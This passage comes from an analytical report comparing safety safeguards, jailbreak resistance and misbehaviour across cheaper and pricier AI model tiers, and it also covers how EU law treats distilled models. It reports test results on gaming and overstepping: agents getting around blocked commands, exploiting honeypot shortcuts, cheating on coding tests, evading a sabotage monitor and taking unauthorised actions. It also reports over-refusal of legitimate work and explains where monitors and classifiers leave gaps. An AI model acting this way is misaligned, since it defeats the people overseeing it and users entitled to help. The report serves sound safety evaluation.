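| Topical classifier that reads internal signals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Activation classifiers that can pause an answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasoning monitor that can block an answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account review | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sol, Terra and Luna all have the reasoning monitor, but it may check fewer of Luna's dangerous conversations. Only the standard type of topical classifier can send Luna's conversations to the monitor, whereas either type can do so on Sol and Terra.

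OpenAI tested the topical classifiers and the monitor together on difficult examples. The combined system caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. OpenAI gave one figure per subject for the whole model family, so it is unclear whether the system catches a smaller share on Luna.

OpenAI's published jailbreak results also concern Sol. Using the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with blocking switched off, 10.0% with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. The UK's AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours.

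Several layers of safeguards help because one can catch what another misses. OpenAI trains refusals into its models separately from its classifiers, so that both are less likely to fail on the same request. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of Astra that, with its biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. Versions with all safeguards on refused every time, and OpenAI fixed the model itself after SecureBio reported the problem. A model with fewer run-time safeguards has less protection against a training failure like this one.

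### Whether Luna's capability justifies the difference

OpenAI says it gave the three models different safeguards because their capabilities differ, although it rated all of them High. This reason is fairly convincing for cybersecurity. On OpenAI's hacking challenges, Terra did better than GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, while Luna scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI had treated both older models as High in cybersecurity and released them before introducing activation classifiers. Luna therefore has roughly the protection that OpenAI had considered sufficient for flagships of similar skill.

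Results from August support this. OpenAI had the ChatGPT version of Luna carry out simulated attacks on computer networks, and it succeeded in 8 of 13 scenarios. Sol succeeded in 10 of 12, and GPT-5.5 in 12 of 13. Luna also scored below the High threshold on a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications.

Still, safeguards that were enough for GPT-5.4 may not be enough for Luna. Attackers have had more time to learn to defeat the older classifiers, and Luna's low price lets them make many more attempts.

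The capability argument for lighter safeguards on cheap models is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Luna answered 49.1% of its virology questions correctly and GPT-6 Sol 50.6%, both far above the High mark of 31%. Luna was 7 to 10 percentage points behind Sol on the other three High-level biology tests. The gap in cybersecurity was much wider. On ExploitGym, Luna turned 11.6% of the software flaws into working attacks, about half of Sol's 22.1%. If OpenAI matched safeguards to capability separately in each area, the case for using activation classifiers on Luna would be stronger for biology than for cybersecurity.

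OpenAI kept this division in GPT-6, giving Sol and Luna the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 versions. Luna therefore still had no activation classifiers in September. OpenAI had also passed up a chance to add them in the August update, which left Luna's safeguards unchanged.

### What it costs to check a request

OpenAI's prices show how much more a separate monitor adds, proportionally, to the cost of using a cheap model than an expensive one. Suppose a monitor costs $0.10 per million tokens it reads, the price OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Luna's input. If a customer sends a 3,000-token request and gets a 1,000-token answer, the monitor reads all 4,000 tokens for $0.0004.

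| | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the request and answer | $0.0160 | $0.0008 |
| Cost of the monitor | $0.0004 | $0.0004 |
| Monitor's share of the price | 2.5% | 50% |

Safety checks can use a large share of computing power. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* states that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches. Those launches may have included image and video generators, where the company uses its reasoning monitor to check outputs step by step. If the rest of the computing became 80% cheaper and the checks did not, the checks' share of the total cost would rise from 16% to 49%.

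OpenAI therefore avoids running the monitor on everything. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that smaller, faster classifiers choose what the monitor reads. The average cost of checking a request is then

*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ is the cost of the fast classifier, *c*₂ is the cost of the monitor and *f* is the share of requests that reach it. If *f* is 2%, the monitor in the example takes 1% of Luna's price instead of 50%. The share may well be lower on a cheap tier, since few invoices mention viruses or hacking.

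OpenAI also sometimes lets the monitor work in the background while the user reads the answer. This saves waiting time but not computing power.

Anthropic has cut its costs in a similar way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a system with one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The system increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

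The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses lightweight classifiers to screen all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more computing power. It used one-fortieth of the computing power of a single classifier that reads every exchange in full, and it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Cutting an overhead of 23.7% by a factor of 40 would leave about 0.6%. If the model cost a tenth as much to run, the same checks would add only about 6% to that cost.

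### Reading the model's own signals

Much of this saving comes from probes, which are very simple activation classifiers. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in one list by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*,

where the *h* values are the activations, the *w* values are the weights and *b* is a constant. A high score suggests that the model is dealing with a harmful request.

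The probe adds very little computation, even on a small model. A model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion operations per token. If the list has 8,192 numbers, the probe adds about 16,000 operations, or one for every nine million that the model performs. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a list half as long, it adds about one for every two million.

Kramár and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing probes that worked on short texts often failed on long ones, so they designed new versions to handle long texts. They got the best accuracy at low cost by combining a probe with a language model that acts as a second classifier. Google now uses such probes on Gemini.

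A probe also works only on the model it was built for, because different models represent the same idea with different numbers. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Activation classifiers therefore replace a cost on every token with a one-time cost for each release. OpenAI released four versions of Luna between July and October 2026, and each might have needed its own classifiers.

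Running costs are therefore a poor explanation for what Luna lacks. A lab trying to save money on every token would keep the activation classifiers and cut back on the reasoning monitor, but OpenAI did the opposite on Luna.

Cost could still matter in two ways. Building classifiers takes specialists' time, which OpenAI may prefer to spend on its stronger models. Adding a topical classifier also sends more conversations to the reasoning monitor, which raises *f* in the formula. But if those extra conversations are dangerous ones the standard classifier missed, finding them is the purpose of the safeguard.

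### The same filters on Haiku and Opus 5

A developer can sell a model cheaply without weakening its filters. Anthropic (2026) treats its newest cheap models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1. Both models have the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, including automated filters that detect and block requests for such help.

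If the filters cost the same per token on each model, they take up a share of the new Haiku's price 50 times as large as their share of Opus 5's. Anthropic added them to Haiku anyway. The new model costs less than Haiku 4.5, which had the lighter ASL-2 protections, but it has stronger protections because it is more capable. The cheaper type of classifier may have made the filters easier to afford.

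Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 the same filters as Opus 5, although Haiku scored lower on four automated tests related to CB-1. OpenAI, by contrast, varies its safeguards among models with the same High rating. Anthropic did economise on Haiku's testing, using only automated tests to measure its ability to help with these weapons and omitting the tests with human experts and participants that it runs on its most capable models.

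Anthropic still gives its flagship, Opus 5.5, broader filters, which also restrict some biology research that could be used for good or harm. Sonnet 5.5 does not have these filters, although it scored close to Opus 5.5 on three tests related to known weapons. Anthropic's reason is that Sonnet is much less able to help develop new weapons and has trouble with long, open-ended research. Outsiders can compare this difference in capability with the published results, and it could explain the difference in filters without price being a factor.

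### Monitoring what agents do

The safeguards described so far mainly stop people from misusing a model. A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for, especially when it uses tools to change files or send data. In September, OpenAI began monitoring customers' use of GPT-6 Astra for this kind of misalignment.

The monitor reads Astra's chain of thought, its actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs. It looks for signs that the model is going beyond its instructions, for example by moving sensitive data or making destructive changes that the user did not request. If it finds a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to continue.

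The monitor runs alongside Astra, so the model may do some damage before the monitor intervenes. Coverage also depends on how a customer connects to the model. OpenAI doesn't use the monitor with an older programming interface in which Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. With some other requests, the monitor can send an alert but cannot link the steps of a task or pause the work.

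OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the monitoring covers all of Astra's tool use outside the company "with significant compute cost". OpenAI described no such monitoring for customers who use GPT-6 Sol or Luna. Those two models took their safeguards from GPT-5.6, which did not have this customer monitoring, although OpenAI had monitored GPT-5.6 Sol for misalignment when its own staff used the model.

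Capability explains part of this difference. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so Astra could break into a well-protected system without authorisation. Sol and Luna are much less able to do that. But they can still cause more ordinary accidents, such as deleting the wrong files or sending private data to the wrong person, and low capability is a poor reason not to monitor for those.

Cost is a more likely reason here than for the activation classifiers. Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, so a topical classifier can skip them. An agent can exceed its instructions in any task, including processing invoices, so a misalignment monitor has to read far more. If it read every token at the price in the earlier example, monitoring would cost half of what a customer pays for Luna.

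Luna has a cheaper check in Codex called Auto-review, in which a separate model assesses certain commands before they run outside a restricted area of the computer and can block them. Reading only the riskiest commands costs much less than reading all of an agent's reasoning and actions, but it would miss harm that the agent can do inside the restricted area.

### Retrying a blocked request on a weaker model

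Strong safeguards also block harmless requests. In tests by SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI faced the same problem in July, when it introduced cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol that blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models.

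When a safeguard blocks a harmless prompt by mistake, the user can retry it on a less capable model. A security engineer, for example, can still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. This makes the weaker models part of the safety system and lets OpenAI make the flagship's safeguards stricter without losing as many customers.

Blocked requests are much more likely to be harmful than ordinary ones. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and that the flagship's safeguards block 80% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. They then block 80 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so harmful requests make up 7.4% of blocked requests but only 0.1% of all traffic. If every blocked user retries on the weaker model, harmful requests are 74 times as common among those retries as in overall traffic.

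All three GPT-5.6 models share the reasoning monitor, so the monitor should block a clearly prohibited request again when it reaches the weaker model, and repeated attempts can lead to an account review. However, the fallback is useful only if it answers some requests that the flagship's safeguards stop. This could be another reason to leave activation classifiers off Luna, though OpenAI does not say so.

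Letting users retry blocked requests on a fallback model is safe only while that model is much less able to help with them. That assumption is reasonable for attacks on recently disclosed software flaws, where GPT-6 Luna failed every challenge in OpenAI's test, but weaker for virology, where Luna scored almost as well as GPT-6 Sol. If OpenAI lets users retry Sol's blocked virology questions on Luna, someone with bad intentions would lose little by switching and would face fewer safeguards.

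## How smaller and larger models compare on safety tests

Smaller models are not generally less safe than larger ones from the same family. They refuse openly dangerous requests about as often, but they make more factual errors, and in OpenAI's GPT-6 family they give in to most kinds of jailbreak more often. In several tests of AI agents, however, the smaller model misbehaved less. Results often differ more between generations than between sizes, so the fairest comparisons are between models that a lab released at about the same time.

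Most published scores come from the labs' own tests, usually with run-time safeguards switched off. They therefore measure how well training worked, not how much harm would reach users of the finished product.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna

OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models together and gave them many of the same tests. One measures the share of commands hidden in search results and data from other software that the model resists. Another measures the share of safe answers to severe biology requests, the most dangerous kind in that test. HealthBench Professional grades answers to clinicians' questions from 0 to 100 and deducts points for long answers.

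| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting hidden commands | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| Safe answers to severe biology requests | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 57.7 | 55.7 |

Only the health scores follow the order of model size, and the biology scores are almost identical. Terra, the middle model, resisted hidden commands best, failing against 5.4% of attacks compared with 9.0% for Sol and 10.3% for Luna. On an easier set of hidden commands, OpenAI found that each model resisted at least 99.9% of them.

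Even in health, Luna scored higher than the previous flagship, GPT-5.5, which got 51.8. Sol, Terra and Luna were much closer on HealthBench Consensus, which grades only the points that several doctors agreed were important. Sol scored 95.5, and the other two scored 95.1. Luna seems to have less specialist medical skill than Sol but seems to meet basic standards about as often.

Larger models tended to make fewer factual errors when OpenAI tested them on old ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a mistake. They were also better at finishing complex tasks without overwriting the user's work. A model fails that test if it damages the user's files or can't do the task, so the lower scores of Terra and Luna do not prove that they damaged files more often.

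### Jailbreaks and the GPT-6 family

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna within three weeks of each other and tested all three on a fixed set of jailbreaks. It had instructed other AI models to write these jailbreaks to defeat older GPT models. The table shows the share of attacks in which each model refused to give unsafe help.

| Topic | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
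|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Severe biology | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Moderate violence | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Severe violence | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Within the GPT-6 family, smaller models resisted attacks less well in four of the five topics, though Sol and Luna's results on severe violence were too close to tell which did better. The gap was widest in biology, where 27% of the severe attacks succeeded against Luna and 1.8% against Astra. The exception was cybersecurity, where Luna did better than Sol, perhaps because it refuses more requests of every kind, as OpenAI warned.

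The difference between generations was much larger. GPT-6 Luna resisted 73% of the severe biology attacks, compared with 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose input tokens cost 50 times as much at launch. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol, because OpenAI designed the attacks to beat models from Sol's generation. But half the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the newer models had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

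Size mattered much less when nobody disguised the request. Astra and Sol gave safe answers to 99.8% of severe biology requests, and Luna to 98.5%. A small model may answer obviously dangerous questions as safely as a large one does, but be more likely to give an unsafe answer when a clever story disguises the request.

The health scores also moved closer together. On HealthBench Professional, Astra scored 64.7, while Sol and Luna tied at 60.8, slightly above the old flagship's 60.5. The tie depends on the adjustment for length, which raised Sol's score because its answers were very short. Without it, Luna would have led Sol 61.2 to 59.5.

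### Agents that try too hard

OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 model, Sol, was more likely than the smaller Luna to break rules while working as an agent. Sol tried to get around blocked commands more often, though both models mostly repeated nearly the same command after an instruction from the system to stop.

The gap was wider on a honeypot test, in which OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking problems with a forbidden shortcut planted as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take the shortcut in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%. Luna tried in 19.7% and succeeded in 9.9%.

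Luna's lower rate may partly reflect weaker skills. Its attempts succeeded only half the time, compared with about 89% for Sol, so Luna may also have been worse at noticing the shortcut. OpenAI suspects that Sol's persistence partly explains why it sometimes exceeded users' instructions in other tests. An agent that gives up early has fewer opportunities to break a rule, even if it is no more careful.

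No GPT-6 model tried to use the honeypot. Only Luna tried to get around a blocked command, and it never succeeded.

In a test with a message board for AI agents, however, Luna, the smallest GPT-6 model, behaved best. In runs where it found the board, it never tried to communicate with the other agents and never took a specified unauthorised action. Among the runs in which they found the board, Astra tried to communicate in 27% but never took the unauthorised action, while GPT-6 Sol tried to communicate in 26% and took the action in 11%. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to communicate in 84% of runs and taken the action in 52%, so the difference between generations was again larger than the difference between tiers.

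### Haiku 4.5's alignment audit

In its launch post for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic called the model its safest by one measure, with a significantly lower rate of misaligned behaviour than Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 is the better comparison for the effect of size because Opus 4.1 is from an earlier generation.

The measure came from an automated audit by Anthropic, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented situations for the model under test. Sonnet 4.5 could play the user, supply fake tools and their results, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. It then graded 830 transcripts for deception, cooperation with terrorism, self-preservation and other bad behaviour.

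Sonnet 4.5 graded both itself and the smaller Haiku, which is a possible weakness. Any bias toward its own answers should have helped Sonnet, but Haiku still scored slightly better. The scores were averaged over all the scenarios, including many where a given kind of misbehaviour was unlikely to come up, so they can be used to compare the two models but not to estimate how often either would misbehave in real use.

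A more serious problem is that about 9% of Haiku's transcripts included explicit speculation that it might be under evaluation. That rate was somewhat higher than Sonnet 4.5's and over three times Opus 4.1's, even after Anthropic had filtered out unrealistic scenarios. A model may behave better when it identifies a scenario as a possible test, so this could explain part of Haiku's advantage.

Haiku's suspicion that it was being tested also largely invalidated three other tests, in which Anthropic tried to tempt it into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. Haiku behaved almost perfectly in them, but Anthropic did not treat this as good evidence of safety.

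Anthropic checked Sonnet 4.5's internal signals for hidden awareness of being tested, but it didn't do the same for Haiku because it reserved this work for more capable models. Its assessment of Haiku in the system card is fairer to the evidence than the one in its launch post. In the system card, Anthropic called Haiku's alignment strong and probably slightly better than Sonnet's, but said it was not confident about such a fine comparison.

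Smaller models are not always more likely to suspect that they are being tested. In a simulation of internal programming work, OpenAI found signs of this suspicion in 8.8% of Astra's runs and 4.8% of GPT-6 Sol's.

Later Claude models don't show a simple link between size and alignment either. In 2026, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was less aligned than recent models from the larger Opus and Mythos classes. But in the same kind of audit, Mythos 5.1, the most capable of these models, behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Sonnet 5. The models came out at different times, so differences in training methods could explain the order as easily as size could.

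### Refusing the wrong requests

A model can score well on refusing harmful requests by refusing too much, so a fair comparison must also include harmless requests. Anthropic's test for Claude Code, its programming tool, includes 49 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware, and 61 that are harmless or have legitimate uses, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities.

With the instructions that Anthropic wrote for the product, the smaller model, Haiku 4.5, was more cautious than Sonnet 4.5 but worse at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones. Haiku refused 99.2% of the malicious prompts and Sonnet refused 95.5%. But Haiku helped with only 87.7% of the legitimate ones, while Sonnet helped with all of them.

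A year later, Haiku 5.5 again refused a larger share of harmful requests than Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 in one test. Pogorelec reported that it refused about 82.6% of them when operating a computer. Opus 5.5 refused the fewest malicious requests in Anthropic's agent tests and was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. The difference may reflect how Anthropic balanced refusing attackers against helping security professionals, since a large model that helps more professionals will probably also help a few more attackers.

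Small models are not always more cautious than larger ones. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each wrongly refused 0.02% of simpler questions about sensitive subjects, such as the warning signs of radicalisation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna both answered 98.9% of harmless biology questions. In the next generation, Astra answered 97.8%, Sol 96.4% and Luna 95.8%.

Haiku 4.5 also cheated about as often as Sonnet 4.5 on average, but in different situations. On programming problems that invite a model to write code that passes only the visible tests, Haiku cheated 6% of the time and Sonnet 1%. When the task was impossible, Haiku cheated 30% of the time and Sonnet 53%. An explicit instruction not to cheat lowered Haiku's rate to 23% and Sonnet's by much more, to 20%.

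### Hidden commands and outside tests

Haiku 4.5 stopped 92.5% of attacks that hid commands in simulated email and document services, and Sonnet 4.5 stopped 92.0%. Haiku was weaker when operating a computer through its screen, where it stopped 72.2% of attacks and Sonnet stopped 78.0%. When Anthropic turned on classifiers designed to detect such attacks, Haiku's score rose to 92.4% and Sonnet's to 82.6%. This run-time safeguard more than made up for the smaller model's weakness, so it would be worrying if price pressure led a lab to remove one.

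The security company Gray Swan tested 25 model versions of several sizes against a collection of attacks on AI agents, and Haiku 4.5 had some of the best scores. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025), which introduced this benchmark, found little correlation between an agent's resistance to attacks and its size, its general ability or the computing power it used for reasoning. The paper compared models from many companies, so differences in training could have hidden a modest effect of size.

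On another Gray Swan benchmark, Haiku 5.5 was less resistant to attacks than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Most of its remaining weakness was again in operating a computer through the screen. In Anthropic's tests against attackers that adapt to the model's responses, Haiku largely matched the bigger models. The weakness therefore seems concentrated in computer use, perhaps because a small model is worse at distinguishing which content on a crowded screen to trust.

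### Gemini Flash

The best-known case of a cheap model becoming less safe is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which broke Google's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash in automated tests in 2025. Google attributed part of the increase to false alarms but acknowledged that the model sometimes wrote prohibited content when a user explicitly asked for it. The model also followed instructions more faithfully than its predecessor, including some it should have refused.

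The decline shows that a new version of a cheap model can become less safe while becoming more useful, but not that Flash was less safe than the larger Pro model, because Google was comparing two generations of the same tier. Google now sells Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a result from early 2025 is a poor guide to how they behave.

### Saving money by thinking less

A customer can also cut costs by choosing a lower reasoning effort. This seems to have little effect on refusals. Anthropic tested three models on clearly prohibited requests, with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before answering. The table shows how often each gave a harmful response.

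| Model | Without extended thinking | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.60% | 0.64% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.84% | 0.57% |
| Opus 4.1 | 1.55% | 0.94% |

The larger models appeared to benefit slightly from thinking and Haiku did not, but the margins of error overlap for all three.

Thinking made Haiku 4.5 less even-handed on political questions and Sonnet 4.5 more even-handed. Without thinking, each model treated the two sides substantially differently in 5.3% of cases. If Anthropic ran equal numbers of tests with and without thinking, the models' overall rates imply that thinking raised this figure to about 15% for Haiku and lowered it to about 1% for Sonnet.

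Factual accuracy probably depends more on reasoning effort. GPT-6 Sol and Luna made substantially fewer errors than the GPT-5.6 versions, especially at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI evidently found a way to make quick answers more reliable, which helps the customers who pay least.

Agents might be safer in some respects with less reasoning, since OpenAI linked Sol's excessive persistence to the highest reasoning settings. But the company reported its results on blocked commands and the honeypot at maximum effort. A business that chose Luna for its price would probably use a lower setting, where Luna could behave better or worse.

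Low effort more clearly hurts monitoring. OpenAI measures how well a monitor can detect a given behaviour by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the good ones would score 0.72 out of 1.

OpenAI found that monitors generally did better when the model wrote a longer chain of thought. They also did much better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions and final answers. A model can write much less text at a lower setting. Based on the prices recorded in Willison's drawing test, Haiku 5.5 wrote about 1,900 tokens at the lowest setting and 67,600 at the highest, including the drawing itself.

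Short reasoning is also easier for a model to disguise. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol followed instructions about the form of its reasoning far more often when it wrote about 1,000 tokens than when it wrote about 5,000. The tests show what the model can do when instructed, but they don't show that it hides anything by choice. A customer who lowers the reasoning setting gives a monitor less to read, and the model can manipulate that shorter reasoning more easily.

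Anthropic found something similar in a sabotage test, where it told Haiku 4.5 to secretly carry out a harmful side task, such as sending money to an unauthorised person while paying a user's debts. With thinking switched off, Haiku occasionally evaded the monitor, though less often than other recent Claude models. With thinking on, it succeeded far less often because its reasoning usually revealed the plan.

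Customers can't switch off reasoning in Haiku 5.5, and the default reasoning setting is medium, so a monitor will usually have some reasoning to read. Some misconduct is also obvious without the reasoning. In a separate test of monitoring, a monitor that saw all of GPT-6 Sol's actions caught it every time it exploited a honeypot, probably because the actions were incriminating enough on their own.

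### Skill and training

Small models do worse on some safety tests because they are less capable. Anthropic tested its models for social bias by giving them a short text about two people and asking a question about one of them. When the text contained the answer, Haiku 4.5 was right 71.2% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 82.2% and Opus 4.1 90.7%. But Haiku's wrong answers did not lean strongly toward stereotypes. Its bias score was 0.54%, where zero means no bias, compared with −2.21% for Sonnet and −0.51% for Opus. Haiku was worse at using the information in the text, and more training against prejudice would probably not have fixed that.

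Smaller models also tend to do worse at factual accuracy, specialist medical advice and finishing complex work without damaging it, all of which depend heavily on skill. A lab can improve a small model in these areas, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Luna, but it usually has to make the model better at the work itself. These weaknesses still matter for safety, because bad medical advice can harm a free user even when it results from a lack of skill.

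Whether a model refuses openly dangerous requests depends much more on its training than on its size, and neither company's smaller models consistently refuse less often than its larger ones. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused far less often than ordinary models of the same size, and training them on 1,000 safety examples corrected most of the problem without improving their reasoning.

Resistance to jailbreaks appears to need both skill and training. GPT-6 Sol was no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at laboratory virology and slightly worse at debugging research code, but it resisted 81% of the severe biology jailbreaks, up from 10% for its predecessor. Better training must explain most of that gain. The remaining gap between Astra and Luna could exist because Luna is worse at understanding disguised requests or because it received less of the new training. OpenAI said that it used the same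 types of training for all three models but did not say how much each one got. Price pressure could be responsible if Luna received less training, but if the cause is skill, Luna would probably have the same weakness even at ten times the price.

It is still unclear whether misaligned behaviour changes with model size. Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 5 did worse than larger Claude models, and GPT-5.6 Luna broke fewer rules than Sol in two tests where Luna's weaker skills may have limited its ability to break them. A better test would give a smaller and a larger model only tasks that the smaller one can complete, with shortcuts it can find. Any remaining difference would be much more likely to come from training.

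OpenAI has published even less about how easily a monitor can read its smallest models' reasoning, or how often those models go beyond their instructions in realistic programming work.

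## How laws treat smaller and distilled models

The European Union regulates cheap AI models more tightly than any US state does. Its AI Act requires some documentation for nearly every commercial language model, and risk assessments for models trained with computing power above a high threshold. California's law applies only to models above a threshold ten times higher, as will New York's from January 1, 2027. Neither state law mentions distillation.

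### How a legal minimum works

A legal minimum requires competing labs to run the same basic safeguards, so they all pay for them and none can undercut the others by dropping one.

This works only if the law covers the cheap model and breaking the law costs more than obeying it. In the earlier example, the safeguard cost $25 million a year at the higher volume. California can fine a lab up to $1 million per violation, which is 4% of that. The EU can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that takes in $10 billion a quarter, as OpenAI did in the third quarter of 2026, the EU maximum is about $1.2 billion. Such a fine would outweigh the $25 million saving if the lab had more than about a 2% chance of paying it.

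The EU has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026. It can also demand information from a lab, test a model itself or order the lab to withdraw it.

### European duties for every tier

The AI Act's basic duties apply to "general-purpose AI models". In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) generally includes any model that can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. A model with only one billion parameters typically takes about that many, so Luna and Haiku almost certainly qualify. For every such model it sells, a lab must keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

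AIAL found that OpenAI had published a training-data summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently none for Sol or Terra. The law requires these summaries, so the missing ones may be a breach, unless OpenAI had published them elsewhere or could justify treating the three tiers as one model. AIAL evaluated them on August 4, two days after the EU gained the power to impose fines. The synthetic-data section of Luna's summary, the part most relevant to distillation, scored 93% for transparency and 71% for usefulness.

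Under the EU AI Act, developers of some cheap models have lighter duties or more time to comply. For models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, such as GPT-4.1 mini, developers have until August 2027. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical documentation, unless the model belongs to the Act's higher-risk class. Developers of some of the downloadable models that helped push prices down may therefore have fewer duties than their commercial competitors.

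### The threshold for systemic risk

The Act's main safety duties apply only to models "with systemic risk". Their providers must assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also add a model below that level because of its capabilities or its impact.

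For a standard language model, the guidelines estimate training compute as

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Generating text takes about a third as much computation per token, or 2 × *P*, because the model doesn't have to adjust its parameters.

Under the Commission's rules for distilled models, a lab must count the computation a teacher model uses to write private training data, including examples the lab throws away. If the teacher writes 100 answers and the lab keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The lab does not have to count the computation used to train the teacher or to generate publicly available data. Safety testing doesn't count either, so more testing can't push a small model over the threshold.

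### A distilled model near the threshold

Suppose a lab trains a student model with 60 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Its teacher model has one trillion parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 2 trillion tokens of private examples, and the lab keeps a quarter of them for the student's training data.

| Computation | Estimate | Operations | Counts toward the student's total |
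|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 60 billion × 20 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Writing the examples | 2 × 1 trillion × 2 trillion | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 1 trillion × 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | No |

The student's total is 1.12 × 10²⁵, so the law presumes systemic risk. The student's own training was below the threshold, but the compute the teacher used to generate text brought the total above it. If the teacher had generated half as much text, the total would have been 9.2 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold.

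The lab could also get under the limit by publishing the teacher's examples, which would then no longer count. Few labs would want to, because rivals could train their own models on them. Using the margin of error is more practical. The Commission accepts a lab's best estimate if it is accurate to within 30%, and an estimate of 8.7 × 10²⁴ would be close enough to the true figure in this example.

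The result also depends on the type of distillation. If the teacher supplied probabilities for all 20 trillion training tokens, it would have to process every token, which would take about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The guidelines do not mention this case, but their general rule is to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. Under that rule, the lab would be far over the threshold.

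It is harder to say whether the student is legally a new model. The Commission treats everything a lab develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, and it says distillation makes the boundaries hard to draw. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, concludes that the original model's computing power counts toward whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. If the same applied to the systemic-risk threshold, even the student with half as many examples would be far above it.

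The guidelines' annex supports a narrower reading, because it excludes the computation used to train a teacher. The two passages fit together best if the computation a lab must count depends on the student's starting parameters. Under that reading, a lab that prunes its flagship and repairs it by distillation has to count the flagship's training, because it reuses the flagship's parameters. A student that starts from random parameters has its own pretraining run, so its computation is counted separately. The Commission says it will always have to assess individual cases.

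Outside companies that modify a model have more freedom. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety. Wang and colleagues made an 8-billion-parameter model much safer with six GPU hours of training, and a similarly small amount of harmful training could probably make a model much less safe without the company taking on a provider's duties.

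### Lighter duties for similar models

Labs can show that they meet the systemic-risk rules by following a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's safety commitments, which include a shortcut for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment or been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The lab must also know it well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

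The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The lab foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
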